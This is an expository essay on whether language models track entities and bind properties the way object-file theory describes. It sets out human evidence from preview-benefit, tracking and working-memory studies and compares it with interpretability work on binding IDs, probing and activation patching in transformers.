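# Do language models track entities and bind properties as object-file theory describes?

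## Object files, the binding problem and how a transformer reads text

The binding problem is the question of how a system that represents several things at once keeps the features of each thing together. Suppose a person looks at a red square and a blue circle. Vision registers red, blue, square and circle, but it would register the same four features for a blue square and a red circle. People rarely confuse the two scenes, so the mind must also record which color goes with which shape. Psychologists call this binding. When binding fails in perception, a person may report a red circle that was never there, a mistake known as an illusory conjunction.

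Readers face the same problem. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A reader who knows only that the text mentions two people and two countries can't say which city Bob lives in. A language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, faces this difficulty whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind. The model can store general facts, such as that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, in its weights, the numbers that training sets. But it has to use its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, to work out who lives where in this particular text.

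Object-file theory, an influential account of how people track things and their features, holds that people open a temporary mental record for each thing they are following, attach features to the record and update it as the thing changes. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have found mechanisms in language models that resemble parts of such a record. Whether these mechanisms amount to object files depends on exactly what the theory claims.

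### Kinds and particular things

Yu and Lau (2023), in *The Binding Problem 2.0*, doubt that the brain could solve the binding problem solely with cells that respond to particular combinations, such as red squares or blue circles, a solution that would need no object records. They note that people easily bind features in combinations they have never met before and can see two nearly identical objects as two. They also cite patients with simultanagnosia, who after brain damage struggle to see more than one object at a time and have particular trouble matching features to the right object.

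Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiological hallmarks for event relations and event roles in working memory*, imagine two flowers that differ only in location. A screen then hides them, but the viewer still believes there are two flowers behind it. The concept of a flower cannot explain this, since it applies equally to both. The viewer seems to need two records, one for each flower, that match in everything but location. Yu and Lau make a related point about a yellow cat. Someone who notices that the cat is yellow does not conclude that cats in general are yellow. The color is added to the record of that cat and does not change the general concept.

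An object file is a record of that sort: a temporary mental record of one particular thing, which holds the thing's features and changes as the thing moves or changes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs set out the theory in a 1992 paper. In a later review, Treisman and Kanwisher (1998), in *Perceiving visually presented objects*, separate the representation of an object as a person currently sees it, an "object token", from the recognition of what it is, say a banana, which they call an "object type". (In language modeling a token is something quite different, a piece of text.)

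### What the theory claims

Five claims in this tradition are specific enough to test for in a machine. The first and last owe much to a related theory, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's account of visual indexes.

1. *Each thing gets an index that is separate from any of its features.* An index is a marker that picks out one thing without describing it. Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, likens it to the words "this" and "that": a person can point at something and say "that" with no idea what it is. Another comparison is a finger resting on a moving object. The finger stays in contact and conveys nothing about color or shape.

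2. *Features attach to the index.* Red and square go together because both hang on the same index, and they need no direct link to each other. Green and Quilty-Dunn (2021), in *What Is an Object File?*, add a more specific proposal, that a file stores features of different categories in separate slots, with a discrete symbol for each feature. Color would sit in one slot and shape in another.

3. *The same file persists when location or features change.* A ball that rolls across the floor and passes into shadow is still one ball, with one file. Treisman and Kanwisher count this continuity across motion and change among the jobs that object tokens do.

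4. *People update a file's contents and consult them.* In a lecture covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, Treisman said that when an object moves or changes, "the object file is updated and its earlier state erased". Not everyone would erase so thoroughly. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, define an object file as keeping information about features that a person perceived recently as well as those the person perceives now.

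5. *Only a few files are open at once.* Pylyshyn, in *Some Assumptions of the Visual Indexing Theory (FINST Theory)*, puts the supply of indexes at about four or five, for which parts of the visual scene compete. Treisman and Kanwisher cite evidence that about four object files survive an eye movement. The number is in dispute, and so is the idea of a fixed number: some researchers prefer a shared pool of resources, which runs down faster when each item has more features to remember.

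These claims were originally about vision, whereas the models in question mostly process text. Yu and Lau argue that binding extends well beyond vision. In their example, a person looks at a yellow cat while a companion says "this cat is naughty". The person sees that the cat is yellow and learns through language that it is naughty, and has to bind both properties to the same cat. People may use a single index for both, or they may have separate indexes for what they see and what they understand, which then need to be connected. Yu and Lau leave this open, and they note that researchers know less about capacity limits for conceptual features than for visual ones. So the closest human counterpart to a language model is a person following a story, but some of the theory's firmest numbers come from people looking at colored shapes.

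### How a transformer reads text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A full stop usually gets its own token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and this running total is called the residual stream. In the early layers, the total at the word "apple" reflects little more than the word itself. After more layers, it can also reflect what the text has said about the apple. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position.

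A layer adds the output of a small network, which processes each position separately, and the output of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Binding relates one word to another, so the heads are the parts to understand.

A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query at the current position describes what sort of position would be relevant, the key at each position is a label to check against that query, and the value is the content available for copying. The head compares the current query with each key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A larger dot product means a better match. The head scales these scores, converts them into positive weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those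 proportions. It then applies a fixed transformation to the mixture and adds the result to the residual stream. If one position gets nearly all the weight, the head in effect copies from that position alone.

An attention head uses different vectors for matching and copying, so it can find a position by one property and bring back another. This is useful for the binding problem because a head could match on "goes with Box C" and return "watch".

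In the models at issue here, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so later text cannot change what the model has already computed. If a character puts an apple in a box and moves it ten sentences later, the vectors at the first "apple" do not change. Later tokens can still attend to this earlier state, whereas Treisman's object file loses its earlier state when it is updated.

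This restriction also means that a question at the end of a text cannot affect how the model processes the text before it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that, when a text describes objects in boxes, a model cannot selectively track the contents of one box until the query names that box. Before then, it could at best track the contents of all the boxes.

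A transformer can use earlier tokens only while they remain available. A text can exceed the model's maximum length, and some designs limit certain layers to recent text or compress what came before. These limits don't matter for a four-sentence passage, because the model still has the vectors for every word when it processes the question, much as a person might answer questions about a scene while watching a recording of it. This makes the comparison with object files harder. A person who can no longer see the scene has to rely on some memory of it, whereas a transformer might answer correctly without ever having kept an up-to-date record.

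### Probes and patching

Right answers cannot settle the matter, then, and researchers have to look inside. They have two main tools.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. Tang and colleagues used texts in which any of 100 objects could appear in one of seven boxes. For each object, they trained a probe to predict from the activations at the final token which box held the object, or that no box did. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would score well. Tang and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy on only the objects that the text mentioned. They trained a separate set of probes to check whether the activations contained information about which objects had been mentioned at all.

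A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the probe is separate from the model, and no later part of the model may use what it detects. For instance, activations at "apple" might reveal how many letters the word has even if the letter count doesn't affect where the model places the apple. A failed probe is ambiguous too, because the information may be at a token nobody checked or in a form too complex for the usual linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

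Patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers replace some of the activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on a text, such as the one about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and then on a second text with other people and countries. They take the activations at one word of the second text, such as the country in its first sentence, and put them in place of the activations at "France" in the first. Then they ask the model where Alice lives. If the answer switches to the capital of the new country, the activations at that word carry information that the model uses to answer. If the answer is still Paris, those activations had no detectable effect on it.

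In an ordinary run, a change at "France" would spread to every later word, and the experimenters could not tell which position had caused the effect. Feng and Steinhardt therefore freeze the activations at the later words of the text so that the change stays where they put it. Tang and colleagues intervene on single attention heads, replacing one head's output with its output from another run and measuring how far the log probability of the correct object shifts.

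Patching gives stronger evidence than probing, but it can still mislead. It shows only that a component matters for the texts and questions the researchers tried. A swap can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. If the answer stays the same after a swap, a second route may be carrying the same information. The two tools work best together, with probes suggesting where a fact might be represented and patching testing whether the output depends on it.

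Both tools require access to a model's internals, which most researchers have only for open models. Feng and Steinhardt studied the LLaMA and Pythia families, and Tang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. These models are all older and weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their mistakes don't show what current systems are unable to do.

### What each claim predicts for one passage

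Here is a short text of the kind that Tang and colleagues use, which follows a design by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster:

> The apple is in Box A. The key is in Box B. The watch is in Box C. Move the apple from Box A to Box C.

At the end, Box A is empty, Box B holds the key, and Box C holds the watch and the apple. (The key is an ordinary key, not an attention key.) The move is a state change, an event in a text that alters what is true of an entity. Entity tracking means keeping track of what is true of each entity through such changes.

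If a model reading this passage has indexes, its activations at "apple" should include a part that would be the same if the text had said "coin", and that differs from the corresponding part at "key". If we replace that part at "apple" with the one from "key", the model should still treat the thing as an apple but place it in Box B. A model with no indexes might instead link the word "apple" directly to "Box A". That would work for this passage, but not for one with a ripe apple in Box A and a rotten apple in Box B. Links from "apple" to all four features would not specify which apple is in which box, which is the binding problem again.

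Order of mention, which vision lacks, could also serve as an index in text. "The first thing in the passage" picks out the apple without identifying it as an apple. But the phrase still describes the apple by its place in the text, which a bare "this" does not. Someone who holds strictly to Pylyshyn's notion of an index could therefore refuse to count order of mention as one.

The claim about attached features predicts that "apple" and "Box A" share a component that "key" and "Box B" do not. Swapping the boxes' components should then make the model place the apple in Box B and the key in Box A, without causing general confusion. Feng and Steinhardt report a shared component of this kind, which they call a binding ID. If models also have separate slots, as Green and Quilty-Dunn propose for people, it should be possible to change the color the model reports for an apple described as red without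 changing the location it reports.

Persistence is harder to identify. The word "apple" occurs in the first sentence and the last, at two positions with separate residual streams, and the architecture does not mark them as the same apple. If the model has one file for the apple, the second "apple" should take on the index of the first and keep it as the box changes. But attention can also match the two because the words are the same, without representing a continuing object. A stricter test would use "Move the fruit" in the last sentence, so that the model could not rely on the repeated word.

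The strict version of the theory predicts that the model updates its record of where things are before any question is asked. By the final full stop, it should represent somewhere that the apple is in Box C and no longer in Box A. Since the vectors in the first sentence cannot change, the model would have to write the new location at a later token and let it override the old one. A probe at the full stop should then recover the contents of every box, and patching that record should change the answers to later questions. Alternatively, the model may update nothing, and gather the information about Box C from all four sentences only when it processes a prompt such as "Box C contains the". It would then combine the fact that the watch started there with the fact that the apple moved in. Both methods produce the watch and the apple, so the model's answers on this passage alone cannot distinguish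 between them.

Three objects are too few to test the capacity claim, which needs a longer passage with eight or twelve boxes. If there is a fixed set of about four files, accuracy should hold up to about four objects and then fall. If the objects draw on a shared pool of memory instead, accuracy should decline more gradually, though the decline should be steeper if each object also has a color and an owner. The transformer architecture gives no obvious reason to expect either pattern, because every token has its own residual stream, so storage grows with the text. A model could still fail on a long list if the marks on its objects became too similar to tell apart or if attention spread over too many candidates. The earlier tokens would then still hold the information, but the model would fail to retrieve it.

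## The human evidence for object files and its disputes

### Letters in moving frames

The best-known evidence for object files comes from the time people take to name a letter. In the experiments that Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs published in 1992, a participant saw two or more empty frames on a screen. A letter appeared briefly in each frame. The frames then moved to new places, and a single letter appeared in one of them. The participant had to name this letter as fast as possible and did not need to remember the earlier ones.

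Participants named the letter faster when it returned in its original frame than when it appeared in a different one. In an invented example, a participant takes 620 milliseconds to name a letter that was not in the first display, 610 for a letter that returns in the wrong frame, and 590 for a letter that returns in its own. The 10-millisecond difference between the new letter and the misplaced one is ordinary priming, since seeing a letter anywhere makes it easier to recognize a moment later. The further 20 milliseconds come from the letter returning in its own frame. Ordinary priming can't explain them, because the participant has seen both letters before, and neither can screen location, because the frames have moved to places where no letter had been. Researchers call this advantage the object-specific preview benefit.

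Kahneman and colleagues explained it by a process they called reviewing. When something new appears in an object, people retrieve that object's file and check the new item against it. A match saves time, while a mismatch requires them to update the file. Balaban and Luria, in *Visual working memory's pointer system*, describe this retrieval as mandatory under the proposal, meaning that people do it whether or not it helps them.

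Sasi, Friedman and Lamy (2023) report in *The go no-go reviewing paradigm* that other researchers have found the naming effect hard to replicate, presumably because participants could ignore the first letters. Most later studies therefore asked whether the last letter matched any of the earlier ones. That task gives participants a reason to search their memory, so it can't show that people consult the file automatically. Sasi and colleagues designed a version that forces participants to attend to the first letters without asking them to recall which object held what, and they found the benefit reliably.

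Later variants show that a file can hold more than a stored image. *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* (Block, 2023) describes one in which the word "apple" appears in a box and vanishes, the boxes move for 1.5 seconds, and a picture of an apple appears. People name the picture faster if it is in the box that held the word. In another, people who have seen a picture of a telephone in a box respond faster to a ringing sound if it comes from the side where that box ended up. The benefit can also persist through a blank period of eight seconds. The file's contents are abstract enough to link a written word to a picture, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the theory to reading.

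### Features in the wrong place

Illusory conjunctions are failures of the binding that the preview benefit shows. Feature-integration theory (Treisman and Gelade, 1980), which is older than object files, predicted them. According to the theory, vision registers colors, shapes and other simple features separately and all at once across a scene, but joining the features at one place into an object takes focused attention. People whose attention is elsewhere should therefore sometimes join the wrong features.

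Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982. They briefly showed participants a row of colored letters with a black digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first, which kept their attention on the ends of the row, and then say what they had seen of the letters. They often gave one letter the color of another. They named a color that was nowhere in the display much less often, though the two mistakes should have been similarly common if participants had merely seen the colors badly or guessed. In the talk that the Association for Psychological Science covered, the errors also included colored digits and black letters.

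Since participants reported the letters last, they may have seen some of them correctly and mixed them up in memory. In a 1991 report, Treisman noted that people can identify a feature better than chance even when they put it in the wrong place, but that the wrong place is usually next to the right one. Perhaps people register a rough location along with each feature, or perhaps their attention quickly settles on one half of the display, which narrows the options. Treisman tried to test these explanations by directing participants' attention to particular places. Errors near the attended spot looked much like errors farther away, but participants got so many of the digits meant to direct their attention wrong that the method may have failed.

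The same report contains evidence that people open a record for a thing they have never seen before. Participants saw a green nonsense shape overlapping a red one and had to decide whether the green shape matched a white shape beside the pair. They were slower when the green shape was one they had just ignored in red, even though they had seen it only once before. They could not have had a stored category for an unfamiliar shape, so they must have formed a record of that particular shape while trying to ignore it.

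### Tracking things that look alike

If an index picks out a thing without describing it, people should be able to follow things that share the same description. Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested this in 1988 with a task now called multiple object tracking. Several identical items appear on a screen, and some flash to mark them as targets. Then all the items move independently, and when they stop, the participant has to pick out the targets. A common version has eight disks, four of them targets.

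Most people can track about four targets, but the number depends on the display. In a companion chapter to Block's, the philosopher E. J. Green notes that there is no fixed limit, and Balaban and Luria say that people succeed only if the items do not move too fast or come too close together. People cannot use color or shape to pick out the targets, since all the items look the same, and they cannot rely on remembered starting positions, since the items soon move away from them.

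People also learn surprisingly little about the targets they track. According to Balaban and Luria, they mostly fail to notice when a tracked item changes its features. If each target starts with its own identifier, such as a name, people can tell afterward that a disk is one of their targets but struggle to say which one. We would expect this if tracking relies on an index with nothing attached to it, but it is hard to explain if tracking depends on the contents of a file.

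Position can't fully explain how people follow objects, so a skeptic could not account for tracking just by saying that people follow each disk by the description "the thing that was just there". Balaban and Luria cite an experiment in which two patterns lay on top of each other while their colors, orientations and stripe widths changed continuously. People could still follow each pattern as a single thing.

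However, features do affect whether people see one lasting object. In a version of the moving-frames experiment that Green describes, the objects abruptly changed color on the way. The preview benefit disappeared, as though people had closed the old file and opened a new one, even though each object had moved along an unbroken path. In a tracking study he also cites, the whole display suddenly rotated or zoomed while participants followed their targets. Participants did better when each target kept a distinctive color through the jump than when all the items looked the same, and they did worst when targets traded colors with other items. Trading colors without a jump made no measurable difference. People seem to rely on position while it is informative and fall back on color when it isn't. So a file can persist through some changes, but a large and sudden enough change can end it.

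### How many objects, and how many features

Tracking experiments give a rough estimate of how many objects people can follow. To find out how much people can remember about each object, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel ran a series of memory experiments, published in 1997. Participants saw several colored squares for a fraction of a second and then, after a short blank interval, a second display that was either identical or different in one item. They had to say whether anything had changed. People could keep about four colors in memory. Luck and Vogel then used bars that varied in color, orientation, size and whether they had a gap. Participants did as well when they had to remember all four features of each bar as when they had to remember only one, so with four bars they could remember sixteen features.

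The result suggested that memory has a few slots, each of which holds one object with all its features. Hardman and Cowan observe that researchers have often cited it to show that the number of objects is the only limit, however complicated each object is. That claim is too strong. *Object-based benefits without object-based representations* (2013) found that grouping helps, since participants remembered ten features better when they belonged to five objects than when they belonged to ten, but that people did not store an object's features as a single unit.

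The rival view is that memory is a shared resource, which people can spread over many items by remembering each less precisely. To test it, researchers ask participants to report a color instead of answering "same" or "different". Participants see some colored squares, and after the squares vanish, a marker shows where one of them was. They then pick its color from a continuous wheel. In 2008 Weiwei Zhang and Luck found that some answers clustered around the right color, while others fell evenly around the wheel, as pure guesses would. The share of guesses rose with more than about three items, as expected if each item either gets a slot or leaves no trace.

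Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain pointed out in 2009 that this analysis misses a third kind of answer. Suppose the left square was red and the right one blue, and a participant who is asked about the left square answers "blue". Blue is far from red on the wheel, so the analysis counts the answer as a guess. But the participant may remember both colors well and have confused which square had which. This is a swap error, the counterpart in memory of an illusory conjunction. Bays and colleagues therefore modeled the answers as a mixture of three parts:

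> chance of an answer = (1 − s − g) × curve around the right color + s × average of the curves around the other items' colors + g × flat line

Here *s* is the share of swaps and *g* is the share of guesses. Each curve is bell-shaped, and a wider curve means less precise memory. If *s* is 0.15 and *g* is 0.10, the participant reports the correct item on 75% of trials, with varying precision. Fitting the model to participants' answers gives estimates of *s*, *g* and the width.

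Bays and colleagues found that many apparent guesses were swaps. With the swaps separated out, memory became steadily less precise as items were added, which fits a shared resource. Supporters of slots can explain part of this decline. If there are fewer items than slots, several slots might hold copies of the same item, and averaging the copies would make memory more precise. Precision should then fall until each item has only one slot and level off after that, whereas with a shared resource it should keep falling. The estimates of swaps may also be too high. A person who has forgotten the left square may choose blue because it is a color they do remember, and the model would count this strategic guess as a failure of binding.

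The dispute has since moved toward a compromise. For *Object-based encoding in visual working memory*, Ngiam, Loetscher and Awh (2022) ran four experiments with 30 people each, asking them to report every item in a display of six instead of just one. When only one feature mattered (color, orientation or shape), people recalled it for about three items. When they had to remember two features of each item, they recalled about five features in total but got both features right for only 1.4 to 1.9 items on average. So objects help people remember features, but people still lose individual features from them. Participants also answered accurately only in their first three responses and guessed after that.

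These results best fit a model in which people track about three objects and store each feature of those objects with some probability. For every participant, it fit better than a model in which people store an object's features all together or not at all, and better than one in which they store features independently. Both rival models were extreme, and Ngiam and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone truly believed the all-or-nothing version. A more flexible resource model would be a harder test. Block adds that the limit of three or four appears mostly with small, fixed sets of items, such as letters. With large and varied sets, people can hold many more items, but less precisely.

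### Pointers without content

Researchers in this literature usually call an index a pointer. If people have pointers that carry no content, some brain activity might track how many items a person is remembering, regardless of what they are. In *Storage in Visual Working Memory Recruits a Content-Independent Pointer System*, Thyer, Adam and colleagues (2022) looked for this activity with EEG, which records voltages on the scalp. Participants remembered one to four items for a second. The items were colors in one experiment, orientations in another and both in a third. Irrelevant items brought the total in every display to five, so the number on screen stayed the same however many participants had to remember.

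Thyer and colleagues trained a classifier to predict how many items a person was holding in memory from recordings at 30 electrodes, with chance accuracy at 25%. The important test was whether a classifier trained on one kind of memory worked on another. One trained on colors also worked for orientations, and one trained on single features worked when people remembered two features per item, which doubled the information without adding objects. The final samples had 33, 31 and 20 people, and 20 volunteers took part in all three experiments. In the color experiment, the relevant items were squares and the irrelevant ones were circles, a flaw the other two experiments avoided.

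*A finite set of content-free pointers in visual working memory* reports similar evidence from MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In two experiments with 20 people each, on memory for simple and complex objects, a sustained response over the right rear of the brain grew with the number of objects up to a limit and did not depend on what the objects were. The paper presents this as evidence for a set of about three pointers.

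Both studies found a signal that tracks how many things a person has in mind, but a pointer must also lead to one particular thing. The signal could instead come from mental effort, or from attention spread over more places. The results show that the brain registers the number of objects separately from their features, as a pointer theory requires. They do not yet show that each object has its own pointer.

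Evidence that a pointer leads to a particular thing comes from experiments that break the connection. Balaban and Luria describe a task in which people watch moving shapes and report any change of shape. People almost never miss a change in a shape that stays whole. But if a shape changes just as it splits into two halves that move apart, they struggle to report the change, although it is large and in full view. A moment later they can detect changes again. Balaban and Luria explain that one pointer led to the whole shape, and neither half corresponds to it after the split. On their account, people lose access to the old record and can't update it, so they discard it and open new ones, which Balaban and Luria call resetting.

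Researchers who accept pointers disagree about what pointers connect. For Balaban and Luria, a pointer links a record in memory, the object file, to a thing in the surroundings. Awh and Vogel (2025), in *Working memory needs pointers*, hold that a pointer binds a particular instance of something to its context, such as when and where it occurred. Balaban and Luria regard this as closer to an object file than to a pointer. The difference matters for reading because a character in a story is not in the reader's surroundings. Balaban and Luria's pointer therefore has nothing to link to, but a reader could still tie the character to a place in the story.

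### One kind of file or two

Psychologists can agree on the preview benefit and still disagree about what an object file is. Green and Quilty-Dunn propose that it has separate slots and discrete symbols. They base this on results such as the word "apple" speeding up the naming of a picture of an apple. If the file held only an image of the word, it would not help people name the picture. Separate slots would also explain why people can remember an object's color but forget its orientation. In his later chapter, Green describes a store that keeps past and present features, each labeled as such. The file's contents can change completely, but it remains the same file as long as its index stays assigned to the same thing.

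Researchers also disagree about what people can open object files for. On one popular view, people track only things that are three-dimensional, hold together and have clear boundaries. In *What do object files pick out?*, Green (2018) argues that people can open a file for anything that vision groups into a unit. He cites a supporting experiment in the later chapter, in which shapes broke into fragments that moved as a tight cluster. Participants tracked the clusters as accurately as they tracked whole shapes. This doesn't contradict the splitting experiment, because the two halves there moved apart and no longer formed a group.

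Block would rather drop the concept. He argues that "object file" covers both the representation of an object while a person sees it and the record that person keeps in working memory, and that the two work differently. He holds that perception is iconic, meaning that differences in the representation correspond by degree to differences in the world, as the height of mercury in a thermometer corresponds to temperature. Working memory can preserve remnants of perception, but it embeds them in concepts, which are more like words.

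His case rests on three differences. The first is capacity. People who glimpse twelve letters can report only three or four, but if a tone sounds just after the letters vanish to tell them which row to report, they can report three or four from any row. They must briefly have had about ten letters available, roughly three times what working memory holds. Second, a basic operation of vision makes a striped disk look fainter when a ring of similar stripes surrounds it, but this doesn't happen when people see the disk and the ring one after the other and have to hold the first in memory. Third, working memory adapts to the task. In an experiment by Yuna Kwak and Clay Curtis, people remembered either the tilt of a grating or the direction of a cloud of moving dots. Brain scans showed that they had turned both into something like a single stripe at the relevant angle, though the dots contained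 no stripe.

Block then argues that the preview benefit belongs to working memory. The benefit can last eight seconds, while the more perceptual kinds of visual memory fade within about five. People watching the empty boxes move also do not seem to see the vanished letters. The abstractness that Green and Quilty-Dunn observed would therefore not be evidence about perception.

Quilty-Dunn, in *Remnants of Perception*, replies that information passes from perception to memory too quickly for the two to use different formats. Storing an item in working memory takes about 50 milliseconds, whereas forming a mental image from a word takes about 1.5 seconds. This comparison seems weak, since people may name an image far faster than they can form one from a word.

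His other evidence is stronger. In one kind of display, people see either all the flickering dots moving together or one dot leaping over the rest. When people held a color in mind for an unrelated task, that color affected which motion they saw. Block himself uses apparent motion, among other effects, to identify perceptual representations of objects, so the contents of working memory affect the very process he wants to separate them from.

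Green raises a different objection, about what keeps a representation attached to one object over time. Block suggests that perception can do this without an index, by continuing to represent a thing as cohesive and as moving along a continuous path. But people can track clusters of fragments that have lost their cohesion, and an abrupt color change can end the preview benefit even when cohesion and path are both intact. An index explains both results, because it can stay attached in the first case and be dropped in the second. One might reply that tracking and the preview benefit both draw on working memory, in which case they can't show that perception itself needs an index.

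The philosopher Bence Nanay is even more skeptical. According to the abstract in The Brains Blog's *Bence Nanay will livestream “There Are No Object Files” On March 19* (2021), he argues that representations in the brain's early visual areas are enough to explain the tracking and preview experiments. That explanation would be harder to apply to a preview benefit from a word to a picture, or from a picture to a sound.

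Block's objection weakens a comparison with reading less than it weakens a theory of vision, because someone following a story relies on memory and concepts throughout. Block himself holds that the object files of working memory have abstract contents, and he allows that they may have an index separate from their features.

### From things seen to things mentioned

Linguists independently developed an idea similar to the object file. In his 1969 paper *Discourse Referents*, Lauri Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text to answer questions about it. He reasoned that the machine would need to build a file with a record for each individual the text mentions, and to enter in each record whatever the text says about that individual. A discourse referent is the individual that such a record stands for.

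Karttunen asked when a phrase such as "a car" sets up a discourse referent. "Bill has a car" sets one up, so the text can continue with "It is black", which would make no sense after "Bill doesn't have a car". Some referents are temporary. In "If Ann buys a boat, she will name it after her mother", "it" refers to the boat. But if the next sentence is "It is moored in the harbor", "it" has no boat to refer to, because the first boat existed only under the supposition that Ann buys one.

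Irene Heim turned the idea into a theory of meaning in her 1982 dissertation. A listener, in her picture, keeps a stack of numbered file cards. An indefinite phrase such as "a sailor" calls for a new card, while a definite one such as "the sailor" or "he" calls for an update to an old card. Take the text "A woman met a sailor. She gave him a map." It produces three cards:

- Card 1: is a woman; met 2; gave 3 to 2.
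- Card 2: is a sailor; 1 met 2; 1 gave 3 to 2.
- Card 3: is a map; 1 gave 3 to 2.

The text is true if three real things fit everything on the cards. The numbers are indices that keep the cards apart and connect them, but describe nothing. Two sailors in the text would get two cards even if it said exactly the same about both.

Heim's cards closely resemble object files, but the theories differ in ways that affect what to look for in a language model. A phrase opens a card, whereas attention to something at a certain place and time opens an object file. A card can also stand for a woman who never existed. Heim's theory sets no limit on the number of cards because it describes what a text means, not how much a reader can hold in mind. In the theory's basic form, sentences only add to the cards, so if the sailor later becomes a captain, the card keeps the entry "is a sailor". A fuller version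 would have to record when each entry held. Treisman's object file loses its earlier state when it is updated.

Some evidence suggests that the similarity between vision and language is more than metaphorical. Caulfield and colleagues showed people a red tilted bar among green tilted bars and asked which sentence described the display best. People preferred "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red". In the preferred sentence, the subject names the feature that made the bar stand out, and the predicate names the other feature. Separate experiments found a similar division of roles in object files between the feature that singles out an object and its other features.

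Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. Chang, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Content-independent pointers mediate working memory storage for both visual and verbal stimuli*, reanalyzed EEG data from people who were remembering either words or colors, and found that the same signal reflected the number of items in both cases. Because words and color patches look different, they then ran a new experiment with colored words, in which everyone saw the same kind of display but remembered only the words or only the colors. The common signal appeared again, while other parts of the recording showed whether people were remembering words or colors.

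This makes it more plausible that people use the same pointers for what they see and what they read. However, it is a conference result, and participants remembered separate words on a screen without having to work out that two different words referred to the same thing. A reader of Heim's story has to attach "a sailor" and "him" to one record, and would have to add "the captain" if the sailor were promoted.

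## How models mark which words belong to the same entity

The numbers on Heim's file cards distinguish two sailors without describing either, and language models seem to use something similar. According to Feng and Steinhardt, a model that reads about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand marks "Alice" and "France" as one pair and "Bob" and "Thailand" as another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with the matching mark, called a binding ID. Object-file theory's first claim requires an index that is separate from a thing's features. The experiments give good evidence that the binding ID is separate, but it is harder to say whether it counts as an index.

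### A content part and a binding part

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the activations at a token are roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the word's content and one for the pair it belongs to. For an entity *e* and an attribute *a* in pair number *k*:

> activations at the entity ≈ f(*e*) + b(*k*)
>
> activations at the attribute ≈ g(*a*) + c(*k*)

Here *k* is 0 for the first pair in the text, 1 for the second, and so on. The binding vectors b(*k*) and c(*k*) can differ, as long as the model treats them as a match.

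A simplified example uses the first two sentences of the box passage, "The apple is in Box A. The key is in Box B", and a hypothetical model whose vectors have only four numbers. The first two numbers hold the content, the last two hold the binding part, and objects and boxes use the same binding vectors.

| Word | Content part | Binding part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 1, 0) |
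| Box A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| key | (1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 0, 1) |
| Box B | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 1) |

To find the apple, the model compares the last two numbers at "apple" with the last two at each box. The dot product is 1 for Box A and 0 for Box B, so the model answers "Box A".

Now we exchange the binding parts of the two boxes by adding (0, 0, −1, 1) to Box A and subtracting it from Box B. Box A becomes (2, 0, 0, 1) and Box B becomes (0, 2, 1, 0). The apple's dot product is now 0 with Box A and 1 with Box B, so the model puts the apple in Box B and, by the same arithmetic, the key in Box A. The first two numbers have not changed, so the model can still output the right letter for each box. If we also exchange the binding parts of the apple and the key, the model again puts the apple in Box A and the key in Box B.

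A cloakroom works in much the same way. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the other half to the owner. The number describes neither the coat nor the owner, but if someone swaps the tickets on two coats, each owner gets the other's coat.

The exchange requires only the difference between two binding vectors, which can be estimated even though a binding vector never occurs without some content added to it. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activations at the first country in one text from those at the second country in another, and averaged the results over 500 samples. The countries vary from text to text, so their content cancels out on average, leaving the effect of coming second instead of first.

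### Swaps within a text and between texts

The main experiments used LLaMA-30b, a model from 2023, and texts about two people and two countries. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer after each exchange.

| Binding parts exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% |
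| The two names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

After the exchange, the model gave the other person's answer almost every time, so its scores were near zero. If the exchange had only damaged the model's representation of the text, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Random vectors of the same length made no difference.

The account also requires that the activations at "France" contain nothing else that matters for the answer, such as a direct link to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability and test it with their patching experiment. Suppose they replace those activations with the ones at "Italy" from a text that begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. If the new activations link Italy directly to Carol, the model should no longer be able to tell where Alice lives. If they only mark Italy as part of the first pair, the model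 should place Alice in Rome, and the results matched this prediction. When the experimenters replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person and spread its probability about evenly when asked about the old one.

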